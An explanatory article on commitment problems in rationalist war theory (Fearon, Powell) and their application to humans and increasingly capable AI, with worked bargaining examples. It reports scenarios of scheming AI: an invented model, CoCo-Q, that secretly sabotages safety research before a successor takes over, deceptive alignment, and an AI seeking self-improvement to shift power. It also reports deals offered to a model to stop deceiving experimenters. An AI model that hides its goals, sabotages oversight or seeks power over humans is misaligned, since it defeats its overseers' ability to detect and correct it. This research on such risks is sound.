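# Commitment problems under shifting power between humans and increasingly capable AI

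## What is a commitment problem, and why has it been raised about AI?

A commitment problem arises when two sides could agree on a bargain that both prefer to a fight, but the bargain fails because at least one side would later have reason to break it. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states go to war even when their leaders are rational and know how much harm war does. A common case involves a change in relative strength. Suppose a country expects its neighbour to become much stronger. The neighbour may offer generous terms today, but nothing will hold it to them later, so the country may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

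In the 2020s a small number of philosophers, lawyers and AI safety researchers began to ask whether humans and AI systems could face a commitment problem. Developers release more capable AI models every few months. An AI that agrees to cooperate today, or a later model that replaces it, may be able to ignore the agreement in a few years. Humans could also break their promises, since an AI cannot sue to enforce them. The argument's basic structure comes from the theory of war.

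### Why fighting is a puzzle

Wars are costly, yet they keep happening. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sorts the usual explanations into three kinds. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs. They may be rational but selfish, and leave soldiers and citizens to bear the costs. Or they may weigh all the costs and benefits for their state and fight anyway. The article focuses on the third kind of leader, whose behaviour is the hardest to explain. However a war ends, both sides would have been better off if they had agreed on the same outcome beforehand and avoided the loss of lives and money. An explanation therefore has to show why a state that expected to gain from war could not have gained more by negotiating.

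A small model from the literature on war makes this precise. The version here follows *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* by the philosopher Goldstein. Two sides, A and B, dispute something with a total value of 1, such as land or resources. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The war destroys a fraction d, and the winner takes the rest. A's expected gain from fighting is therefore p(1 − d), and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d).

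A will prefer any agreed share above p(1 − d) to war. B receives whatever A does not, so B will prefer an agreement as long as A's share is below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The shares between those limits, which both sides prefer to war, form the bargaining range. Its width is d, the fraction that war would destroy, so the range contains some bargains whenever war destroys something.

Take p = 0.5 and d = 0.2. Each side has an even chance of winning 0.8, so each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. Any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both sides better off than fighting. (Goldstein's preprint gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's expected gain from war. In this example that formula would shrink the range to the single point 0.4.) With the same d, a weaker A has to settle for less:

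| A's chance of winning (p) | A expects from war | B expects from war | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.28 |

Fearon illustrates the same point with two players bargaining over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting would net each player $30 on average, so both would do better with any split that gives them more than $30 apiece.

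In this model, a bargain can be unfair and can leave a weak side worse off than it was before the dispute began. A side with a one in ten chance of winning should accept a 0.08 share if it can get nothing better, even if it used to own half. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that an agreement between humans and a far more capable AI could likewise be peaceful and acceptable to both, yet leave humans worse off than they were before AI existed.

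Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result. The sides must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must not prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. The thing in dispute must also be divisible. This last assumption sometimes seems to fail, as when two princes claim one throne, but Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars. States can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal, and they often have, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

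### Two ways for a bargain to fail

Fearon gives two main reasons why the sides sometimes fail to reach a suitable bargain even though one nearly always exists. These are private information and commitment problems. They call for different remedies, and a single numerical example can show why.

Private information is knowledge that one side has and the other lacks, such as the quality of its own army or its willingness to endure losses. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched, with d still at 0.2, but each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war. Together they want at least 1.12 out of a total of 1, so no division can satisfy both. If they pooled what they know and agreed on the true odds, the range of acceptable divisions from 0.4 to 0.6 would return. Fearon argues that they don't do this because each side has a reason to mislead the other. A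 state that exaggerates its strength may get better terms, and a state that reveals its real strengths may give away how it plans to win. Each side knows this and discounts what the other says.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is one of his examples. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia could defeat Japan, and they made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria in the negotiations of 1903. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own largely untested army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in the negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to succeed.

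Fearon illustrates a commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face the other in an open gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. The usual remedy, cooperating for as long as the other cooperates, does not work because a man who trusts wrongly may be killed before he can retaliate.

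The numbers from the case of mutual overconfidence fit this case too. Suppose A and B are evenly matched in an open war, so that each expects 0.4 from it, and whichever side attacks by surprise wins 70% of the time. An equal split gives each side 0.5, which both prefer to open war. But a surprise attack is worth 0.56 to the side that launches it, so neither side can credibly promise to be content with 0.5. Unlike in the earlier case, neither side is mistaken. Both know the odds and each other's motives, so more openness would not solve the problem. They need someone to enforce the bargain, or some change that makes breaking it unattractive.

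Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars on its own. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a different commitment problem matters more in practice, in which the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has the power to demand better ones. Writers on AI have mostly taken up this second problem.

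### The terms of a bargain with an AI

Applying the model to humans and AI assumes that an AI can have goals of its own. Mohseni treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, which is all the bargaining model requires, so the AI need not have feelings or experiences. Its goals might differ from what the developers wanted because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system directly. They train it by rewarding some behaviour, and Goldstein describes two ways this can go wrong: the reward may fail to capture what the developers meant, or the AI may learn a goal that fits the training situations but leads to unintended behaviour in new ones.

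A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of its developers or of people generally. Misalignment can be clumsy, as in Goldstein's early example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and sexist messages soon after its release in 2016. A scheming AI is a more worrying kind of misaligned AI that hides its goals and acts strategically to advance them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes deceptive alignment as the worry that an AI might behave well for a long time and turn to antisocial goals only when it has enough power to pursue them. A successor model is a later, more capable AI model that replaces an earlier one. A deal, in this literature, is an agreement in which humans compensate an AI for cooperation, such as revealing its misalignment.

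The standard example of a deal comes from *Making deals with early schemers*, a June 2025 paper by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, published by Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from powerful AI. The paper opens with an invented story. In March 2028 an AI company uses a model named CoCo-Q to automate its software engineering. CoCo-Q is misaligned and would like to take power, but it knows it is too weak to succeed. It does most of its work properly but occasionally and quietly sabotages research that might expose it. In December the company deploys a successor, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and can do all of the company's AI research, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. The company had no particular reason to hold back CoCo-R because it never found out that CoCo-Q was misaligned.

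The proposed deal would have changed this. The company gives money to a foundation that works to further CoCo-Q's interests. In return, CoCo-Q shows how it is misaligned and stops sabotaging safety research and tests of its capabilities. It might also report security holes it has found. The company trains the model on documents about the agreement so that it knows about the deal in its other work. As the company confirms that CoCo-Q is keeping its side of the deal, CoCo-Q may spend part of the money on anything harmless. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow (held by a third party) for years, until humans have better tools for checking what the AI did.

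Redwood Research's proposal concerns early schemers, which have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, whether directly or through a successor that shares their goals. Such an AI can expect to be replaced soon by a better model, which may want something quite different. In the bargaining model, its p is at most about 0.01, so if it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should prefer a deal that gives it even a small secure share to a fight. Humans would get a warning about more dangerous models to come. In theory, there is a lot of room for agreement.

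The difficulty is in making the deal secure. Stastny and his co-authors apply Fearon's reasons for bargaining failure to it. The AI has private information, and it has good reason to withhold it until it is confident that humans will not use an admission against it. Both sides also have commitment problems, because humans might not pay and the AI might not really stop. Stastny and his co-authors regard human credibility as the main bottleneck, and they suggest that a larger offer can make up for some of the doubt. If an AI would accept a guaranteed 1% of the resources but thinks there is only a one in ten chance that humans will pay, they have to promise it about 10%. But a very large offer may itself look like a trick. The foundation is also meant to help. An AI cannot own property or sue, but human trustees can hold the money, and the AI then has to trust them more than the company.

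Researchers have run at least one real trial of something like this. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a 2026 article in an online publication about AI, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks, to see whether this would stop it from deceiving the experimenters. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes that the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money changed the model's behaviour no more than an offer to take its objection directly to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models, which is a reason to doubt that the payment was what changed it. The trial is also very different from the case that matters most, because Claude 3 Opus was not a schemer giving up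 a real chance of power.

### How the theory of war reached AI

Some AI researchers knew Fearon's work before anyone applied it to a war between humans and AI. In 2020 he gave a talk at a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists the talk and several of his papers on conflict in its bibliography. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence does not by itself bring cooperation, since humans are competent in most things but have still fought many wars. It lists the inability to commit credibly to an agreement as one of the causes.

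Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, made the full connection between commitment problems and AI. His paper circulated as a preprint in 2024 and appeared in *AI and Society* in July 2025. He calls it the first careful analysis of whether AI and humanity will go to war, and concludes that information failures and commitment problems are both especially likely between them. He limits the claim to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. A much weaker system would pose little threat, and a vastly stronger one would not need to bargain with humans. He defines "war" broadly as any large-scale, sustained and violent conflict over some goal, so his argument covers a single powerful AI as well as a large group of cooperating systems.

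Goldstein asks whether the two sides will fight. The Redwood Research proposal has a narrower aim, to trade for useful behaviour from a misaligned AI while it is still weak. Redwood Research followed it on 21 April 2026 with *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, by Alexa Pan, which treats broken promises as only part of the problem. The AI may doubt that humans will keep their side of a deal, and humans may be unable to check whether the AI has kept its side. Pan also considers that there may be too little to gain from a deal, for example because the people negotiating lack the authority to offer what the AI wants, or are unwilling to offer it.

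## Why does an expected shift in power undo a bargain both sides prefer?

In a one-time bargain, a side that knows the odds always does better by conceding than by fighting. If it offers its rival exactly what the rival expects from war, it keeps everything that war would have destroyed, however large the offer.

The political scientist Robert Powell pointed out an odd consequence of this result in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If private information were the only cause of war, two sides that fully understood each other would never fight. Yet in 1939, the more Britain learned about Hitler's aims, the surer it became that it would rather fight than satisfy him. Some wars must therefore have a cause that better information does not remove. The simple model cannot capture such a cause because it leaves out the future. Land, trade and influence bring benefits year after year, but an agreement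 about them lasts only until one side is strong enough to reopen it.

### The declining side fears the later peace

Fearon explains preventive war, in which the declining side attacks before an expected power shift is complete, with a model of repeated bargaining. In each round, the rising side demands a share of a pie of size 1, and the declining side accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war decides how to divide every later pie. Both sides care somewhat less about later rounds, and a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures how much. If δ is 0.9, a pie in the next round is worth 0.9 of a pie today, and an endless series of pies is worth 10.

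The rising side wins a war with probability p₁ in the first round and with a higher probability, p₂, in every round after that. Its demands in the second round are easy to predict. It will ask for as much as the declining side would accept rather than fight, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ), where c is the declining side's cost of war. In the first round, the declining side compares that future with a war today. The most the rising side can do to keep the peace is to ask for nothing in the first round. If even this would leave the declining side worse off than fighting, it attacks. That happens when

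δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

A small rise in one side's power can be enough to cause war. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, war costs the declining side 2 pies, and the rising side's chance of winning goes from 20% to 25% after the first round. From the second round on, the rising side will demand 0.25 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.45 of each pie. The declining side's share of those later pies is then worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, so waiting gives it at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95. Fighting at once gives it 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, so it fights.

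Neither side has private information, and neither changes its motives. Each knows the odds, what the other wants, and that the other would like to avoid the losses of war. Their agreement that power will shift even helps cause the war, because a declining side that doubted its rival's growth would have less reason to act. Many older accounts trace mistrust between states to uncertainty about each other's intentions. Fearon accepts that such uncertainty matters, but here the mistrust arises because the rising side will have a reason to break its word once it is stronger.

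The declining side also need not expect an attack. It fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a hard bargain with a country that depended on it. One could predict that fewer competing sellers would mean higher prices without a theory of Saddam Hussein's intentions.

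The declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second round rather than accepting worse terms, the rising side would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining side would not need to fight in the first round. But once the second round comes, accepting those terms is at least as good for the declining side as fighting, so its threat to fight is hard to believe.

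Fearon applies the argument to 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, since war would still have been costly, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders thought this would endanger Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but such a promise was hardly worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have been somewhat more aggressive without provoking a war, and it would have been tempted to do so whatever its general intentions. Fearon does not think this logic produced the war by itself. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk a refusal.

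### How much the rising side can promise

The rising side has good reason to prevent a preventive war, since it would have to fight while its chances are still poor. It could offer generous terms, both now and for the future. Powell works out the most generous offer that the declining side could believe. His formula uses four quantities:

- δ is the discount factor, as before.
- B is the value today of every pie from this round on. (It is an amount here, and not the name of a side.) With one pie per round, B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).
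- M₁(t) is the payoff that the rising side can secure by fighting in round t, counting that round and all later ones.
- M₂(t) is the payoff that the declining side can secure by fighting in round t.

In the current round, the rising side can give away at most the whole pie, which is worth 1. From the next round on, it will be able to secure M₁(t+1) by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and a promise to do so is not credible. That leaves at most B − M₁(t+1) for the declining side, which is worth δ[B − M₁(t+1)] today. The best credible offer is therefore

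1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

If the declining side can get more than this by fighting, it fights. The pie today plus the discounted value of all later pies equals the total, so 1 + δB is simply B, and the condition for war becomes M₂(t) > B − δM₁(t+1). Rearranging the terms and subtracting M₁(t) from both sides gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side measures how much the rising side's prospects in a war improve in one round. The right-hand side is what remains of the total after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting. Powell calls this the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by avoiding war. If power shifts by more than the surplus in one round, no credible offer can prevent the war.

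In a dispute between states, let p be the rising side's chance of winning now, Δ the increase in that chance by the next round, and d the fraction of every later pie that war destroys. The condition then becomes (1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d. For very patient states, whose δ is close to 1, this simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the rising side's chance of winning has to increase by more than 25 percentage points in one round for the condition to hold. If war would destroy half or more, the condition can never hold, because that chance would have to increase by more than 100 percentage points.

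If nobody can enforce long-term contracts, the rising side cannot get around the limit by borrowing from a third party against its future wealth to pay the declining side today. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War* that the rising side cannot credibly promise to repay the lender, just as it cannot credibly promise to pay the declining side later.

Patience doesn't help either. In an ordinary repeated game, players who care about the future can cooperate because they fear retaliation. In these models a war removes the loser for good, so nobody is left to retaliate. The more a side cares about the future, the more it values permanent victory compared with the one-time losses from fighting. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the players are patient enough, an expected increase in one side's power leaves no sequence of divisions that both would keep to, however the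 two sides negotiate.

Fearon notes that the rising side could escape this problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, and it may want to, since this could save it from an attack. European states did something similar when they let a rival make "compensating" gains after they had taken territory themselves. Giving up strength this way changes each side's chance of winning a future war, which a promise about future behaviour cannot do.

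Little in the argument is specific to states. Powell lists four conditions: the parties cannot commit to future divisions, each can use some kind of force to lock in a share, using force wastes part of what they are dividing, and the balance of power changes over time. He finds these conditions in models of coups, revolutions and civil wars. For example, a government that is weak now and expects to recover can offer rebels a large share of the country's future income, but the rebels have reason to think it will take the share back. Baliga and Sjöström cite the political scientist Barbara Walter's observation that the sides in a civil war cannot keep separate armies if they settle. Rebels who disarm under a peace deal therefore cause the shift in power that makes the deal unsafe for them.

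### The same rise, fast and slow

A worked example shows why the speed of the shift matters. Suppose the rising side has a 0.2 chance of winning, war destroys a fifth of every pie, and δ is still 0.9. The declining side makes the offers, as in Powell's version but not in Fearon's model. If the declining side fights now, it expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4. The rising side expects 1.6, and the war destroys the remaining 2.

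Now suppose that the rising side's chance of winning will jump to 0.7 in the next round and stay there. It will then be able to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of each pie by fighting, so the declining side will have to leave it that much and will keep 0.44. Even if the declining side gets the entire first pie, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 to it. Fighting now is worth 6.4, so it fights. In Powell's condition, the left side is 0.9 × 5.6 − 1.6 = 3.44 and the right side is 2. The difference, 1.44, is also how much more the declining side expects from fighting now than from waiting.

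Both sides would have preferred a lasting agreement to war. If the declining side kept 0.7 of every pie, it would have 7 and the rising side would have 3, compared with 6.4 and 1.6 from war. The rising side would sign this today. In the next round, however, it could get 5.6 by fighting and only 3 under the agreement, and the declining side knows this before it signs.

If the same rise from 0.2 to 0.7 takes five rounds, at 0.1 a round, the declining side does better by not fighting. It takes the whole pie for five rounds, worth 4.10 today, and then 0.44 of each later pie, worth another 2.60. The total of 6.69 is more than the 6.4 it would get from fighting. The rising side accepts a share of zero for those five rounds because its prospects are improving. Even in the fifth round, fighting would bring it 4.8, while waiting one more round is worth 5.04.

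The table compares the same total rise spread over different numbers of rounds. Fighting at once always gives the declining side 6.40, and the right side of Powell's condition is always 2. The left side of the condition is largest in the first round, so the table shows only its first-round value.

| Rounds the rise takes | Rise per round | Left side of Powell's condition | Declining side's payoff from waiting | Result |
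|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.44 | 4.96 | War |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.64 | 5.46 | War |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.04 | 5.92 | War |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.74 | 6.33 | War |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 6.69 | Peace |

Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. It holds only for the sudden jump, yet the declining side also fights when the rise takes two, three or four rounds. The condition compares one round with the next, while the declining side cares about its total expected loss. Several modest losses in a row can together exceed the surplus from peace even if none does alone.

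Krainin (2015) develops a condition for preventive war that covers such longer shifts. He concludes that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause a preventive war, and that when a shift does cause a war, the war may come only after some delay. He sees this as a link between the bargaining model and power transition theory, which is about changes that take decades. That theory holds that great wars are most likely when a dissatisfied rising state nears parity with the leading one.

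The example produces the same delay if the rising side's chance of winning stays at 0.2 for one more round and then jumps to 0.7. The declining side will fight before the jump, but its odds will be just as good in the next round. It can give the rising side 0.16 of the first pie, which is enough to keep it from fighting, and go to war one round later. This gives the declining side 0.84 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 6.60, more than the 6.40 from an immediate war. The first round is therefore peaceful even though both sides expect the shift.

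The peace in the bottom row of the table depends on the declining side making the offers in every round, which lets it keep all the savings from avoiding war even after it has become the weaker side. If the rising side makes the demands instead, as in Fearon's model, the slow rise leads to war too. After one round, the rising side would leave its rival only what a war would bring it, which is now 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6. The declining side can then get at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04 by waiting, so it fights in the first round. Having the rising side make the demands is also the main reason a rise of only five percentage points was enough to cause war in the earlier example.

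How the cost of war is modeled also matters. Fearon uses a one-off cost. Powell, discussing a related model of Fearon's, notes that if the states are very patient, a one-off cost becomes negligible compared with an endless series of benefits. He prefers to assume that war destroys a fraction of all future benefits, so it stays costly however patient the states are.

Powell's condition is therefore best read as a minimum test. If it holds, no way of bargaining can keep the peace. Peace is possible if it fails, but depends on how the later rounds go, particularly on whether the weakened side can still get a decent share of what peace saves. It seems optimistic to assume that it always could. Slowing the shift makes peace easier in all of these versions, but how slow it must be depends on who will have the stronger position in later talks.

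### Preemptive war and other sudden shifts

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish preventive war, in which the attacker fears a long-term change in the balance of power, from preemptive war, in which the attacker fears an immediate attack. Fearon's two gunslingers have the preemptive problem. Each fears only that the other will draw first, and they would have the same problem if they were equally matched forever.

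Fearon considers three things people might mean by an attacker's advantage, only one of which can lead to preemptive war. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning, a commitment problem can follow. If it only reduces the attacker's losses from fighting, the range of bargains both sides would accept shrinks, but no commitment problem arises. If modern weapons only make total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care mostly about survival may become less willing to fight.

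To see how large the advantage must be, let a side win with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if the other side does. Powell shows that no division will hold when

2f(1 − d) > d

If the two sides are evenly matched and war destroys a fifth of the value, striking first must raise the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to more than 62.5% to undo the bargain. The surprise attack in the earlier example won 70% of the time, well above this threshold.

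The formula looks like the one for preventive war, with 2f in place of Δ, and Powell argues that the resemblance is real. A side that keeps talking gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to its opponent, so the odds move against it by 2f, as they would if the opponent had suddenly grown stronger. Before a preventive war, however, only the declining side has reason to hurry and the rising side wants to delay, whereas a first-strike advantage gives both sides reason to hurry. The two sides can remove that advantage by making surprise attacks ineffective, but it is harder to keep a rising side from growing stronger. As evidence that preventive motives matter more, Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

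Powell also uses the idea to reinterpret disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon had treated these as a separate, if unlikely, cause of war. Powell replies that two princes could always avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances of winning. He compares this to two companies that choose arbitration over an expensive lawsuit. But arbitration helps only if the loser must accept the result, and a prince who loses the draw can still raise an army.

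The shift in power that prevents a settlement can also take place inside one of the two states. Powell considers a ruling faction that bargains with a foreign state while a rival faction waits to replace it. Suppose the two states are evenly matched and war destroys a fifth of the value. Both states, as wholes, would then accept any settlement that gives the ruling faction's state between 0.4 and 0.6 of the value. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if it makes peace and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Whichever faction rules must give the other a tenth of what the state has. Fighting is then worth about 0.33 to the ruling faction, so it would accept a settlement only if its state received at least 0.66. The foreign state will concede no more than 0.6, so they go to war. The two factions could avoid war if the rival could make a binding promise to share generously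 after coming to power, but nothing would hold it to that promise.

### When deterrence costs more than war

The last mechanism in Powell's article involves no shift in power. Most bargaining models count the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of maintaining an army, which states pay every year whether or not they fight. A state may have to spend heavily on weapons to deter its rival for as long as the rival exists. If it fights and wins, it can spend that money on something else.

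President Eisenhower described this problem in 1953, in a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. The Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently thought the United States could deter it, but he feared that paying for this indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment.

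Suppose the two states have total resources of 1 in each round and spend m₁ and m₂ of this on their armies. If they are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when

d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d) × (the advantage of attacking)

The advantage of attacking is a state's chance of winning if it secretly rearms and attacks, minus its chance of winning if its opponent does. In Powell's version, each state chooses the best level of arms for its attack.

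Suppose two states equally split resources worth 1 per round, and each spends 0.12 per round on its army, leaving it 0.38 to enjoy. War would destroy a fifth of the resources, but the winner would have the remaining 0.8 in every round and no rival to arm against. If each state is equally likely to win, each expects 0.4 per round from war, so both would rather fight, even though attacking brings no military advantage. If attacking raised a state's chance of winning from 45% to 55%, a combined military budget of just over 0.12 per round would be enough to make at least one of them prefer war.

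Cheaper deterrence would help these two states, as would an agreement that both reduce their armies. Slower growth would not, since neither is growing. If each spent only 0.05, each would have 0.45 to enjoy in every round, more than the 0.4 it expects from war. But each would then have to trust the other not to rearm in secret and attack.

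## What if a concession itself makes the other side stronger?

So far, the rising side has grown stronger for reasons outside the bargain, such as economic growth. But some things states bargain over are sources of strength. A state that gives up a mountain pass loses the land and becomes easier to defeat in the next dispute, so it has to consider what its rival will demand later.

The Golan Heights, a plateau overlooking northern Israel, are a common example. Israel captured them from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967. Goldstein suggests that no bargain over them was possible because whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage. (He names Lebanon as Israel's opponent there, but it was Syria.) Powell gives the same example alongside Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. Both writers use the heights only as a brief illustration.

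### Small concessions and large ones

Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that the risk of having to concede more later is a good reason for a state to refuse this kind of concession in some cases but not all. In his model, two states share territory worth 1 in each round. State 1 proposes a division, and State 2 accepts it or goes to war. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a gain helps it in a war only from the next round on. War costs each state a fixed amount, and the winner keeps all the territory permanently.

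Suppose two states each begin with half of a territory, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share. War costs each side 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9, holding the whole territory forever is worth 10. State 2 therefore expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. If State 1 demands 0.60 at once, State 2 would keep 0.40 this round and could get 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 by fighting in the next, so accepting is worth only 0.40 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.10 and State 2 fights. If State 1 demands only 0.51, accepting is worth 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9 = 4.00, the same as fighting, and State 2 accepts. State 1 can take another 0.01 in each later round for the same reason. After ten rounds it holds 0.60, the share that would have caused a war if it had demanded it at the start.

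Fearon calls these small, repeated demands "salami tactics". They work because State 2 cannot credibly threaten a costly war over a very thin slice. State 1 keeps demanding slices until State 2 has nothing left, and State 2 ends up no better off than if it had fought in the first round. State 1 gets everything that the two sides save by avoiding war.

How far the concessions go depends on how much territory adds to military strength. Let b be the rate at which State 1's chance of winning rises with its share of the territory. In the example above, b is 1. With the other numbers unchanged, Fearon's formulas give these results:

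| b | State 1's first demand | Where the concessions lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | State 1 keeps 0.60 and asks for no more |
| 0.5 | 0.518 | State 1's share rises towards 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.510 | State 2 loses everything |
| 2 | 0.505 | State 2 loses everything, in steps that grow larger |

The more a concession strengthens State 1, the less State 2 will give up at first and the more it eventually loses. When b is below 1, State 2's strength falls more slowly than its territory, so it reaches a point where it would rather fight than give up any more. When b is above 1, the outcome also depends on the starting point. With b at 2, for example, State 1 would have to make the concessions itself if it began with less than 0.40.

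State 1 makes every proposal in this version, which gives it a large advantage. Fearon finds a similar pattern under other ways of bargaining, as long as either side can choose war in any round and territory keeps moving in one direction. The states tend to settle on roughly equal shares if strength depends only weakly on territory, but a state that starts well behind is likely to lose nearly everything if the dependence is strong. If each state's chance of winning equals its share, however, the outcome depends on who makes the demands.

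### Where gradual concessions fail

The peaceful result needs the same assumptions as the one-time bargain, plus the assumption that a small transfer of territory changes the odds of winning only slightly.

Fearon thinks few leaders would prefer a gamble to a certain outcome of the same average value, since most care a lot about their own survival. An issue can be indivisible when the smallest possible concession is a whole island. If State 2 cares enough about the future, it may refuse to make even a very small concession of fixed size, because the loss of strength is permanent. The two states will then be at peace if their power is roughly balanced or very unequal, but they may fight if it is moderately unequal.

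The odds of winning a war can change sharply when a state loses land along a river or ridge that protects it. Fearon imagines two states with a river running exactly between them. Each can defend itself while it holds its own bank, but is certain to lose a war once it gives up any of it. Suppose State 1 has a 70% chance of winning from the present border. It expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from war and only 5 from keeping its half forever, so it prefers war to the present border. State 2 expects 2 from war. Both would prefer a permanent division that gives State 1 0.65, which is worth 6.5 to State 1 and 3.5 to State 2. But State 2 cannot give up even a little land on its side of the river without becoming defenceless. It would get at most 0.5 in this round and nothing afterwards, which is less than the 2 it expects from war, so it fights.

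Powell shows that his inefficiency condition also explains this war. After crossing the river, State 1 could expect 9 from war. Its prospects would improve by 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1, slightly more than the 2 that the sides would save by keeping the peace. The condition applies even though State 2's own concession would cause the shift.

Powell also asks how large the jump in the odds must be to cause war. If war has a one-off cost, as in Fearon's model, any jump can cause war between very patient states. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the required jump depends on who makes the offers. When the dissatisfied state does, it takes everything that peace saves, and even a small jump can lead to war. When the other state does, the jump must be larger than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of future benefits. Powell thinks natural barriers seldom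 make that much difference.

### When a state chooses to grow stronger

A state can deliberately change the odds by gaining territory or by building weapons. Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth rarely causes a large and rapid power shift by itself, and that most such shifts come from military investment. A state can choose not to make that investment.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that this changes the prediction. If a rival can see a state's decision to arm, it will attack before the new weapons are ready. The state knows this and does not arm, so peace prevails. Preventive war can happen only if the rival is unsure whether the state is arming. A state that can hide its programme may be tempted to finish it before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence.

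Suppose the weaker side's chance of winning jumped from 0.2 to 0.7 in the previous section because of a single decision to arm. If it arms openly, its rival attacks at once, leaving it with an expected 1.6 minus the cost of its weapons. It can get 1.6 without arming, so it has no reason to arm openly. If it can arm in secret, it can expect 5.6 from fighting in the next round, which is worth 5.04 today.

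The rival now has to guess whether the weaker side has secretly armed. Fighting at once is worth 6.4 to the rival. Offering the weaker side 0.16 of the first pie and waiting gives the rival an expected 8.4 if the weaker side has not armed and 4.8 if it has. Waiting is better only if the rival thinks the chance of secret arming is below about 56%. Above that, the rival attacks, even though the weaker side may not have armed.

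### Self-improvement and the off-switch

Goldstein discusses two power-conferring concessions that an AI might want, one of which is a right to improve itself. Greater capabilities make almost any goal easier to achieve, so he expects AI systems to want them whatever their goals are. Humans would have reason to object because a more capable AI is more likely to win a conflict. He writes that "No obvious compromise is possible", since even limited self-improvement brings a limited power shift.

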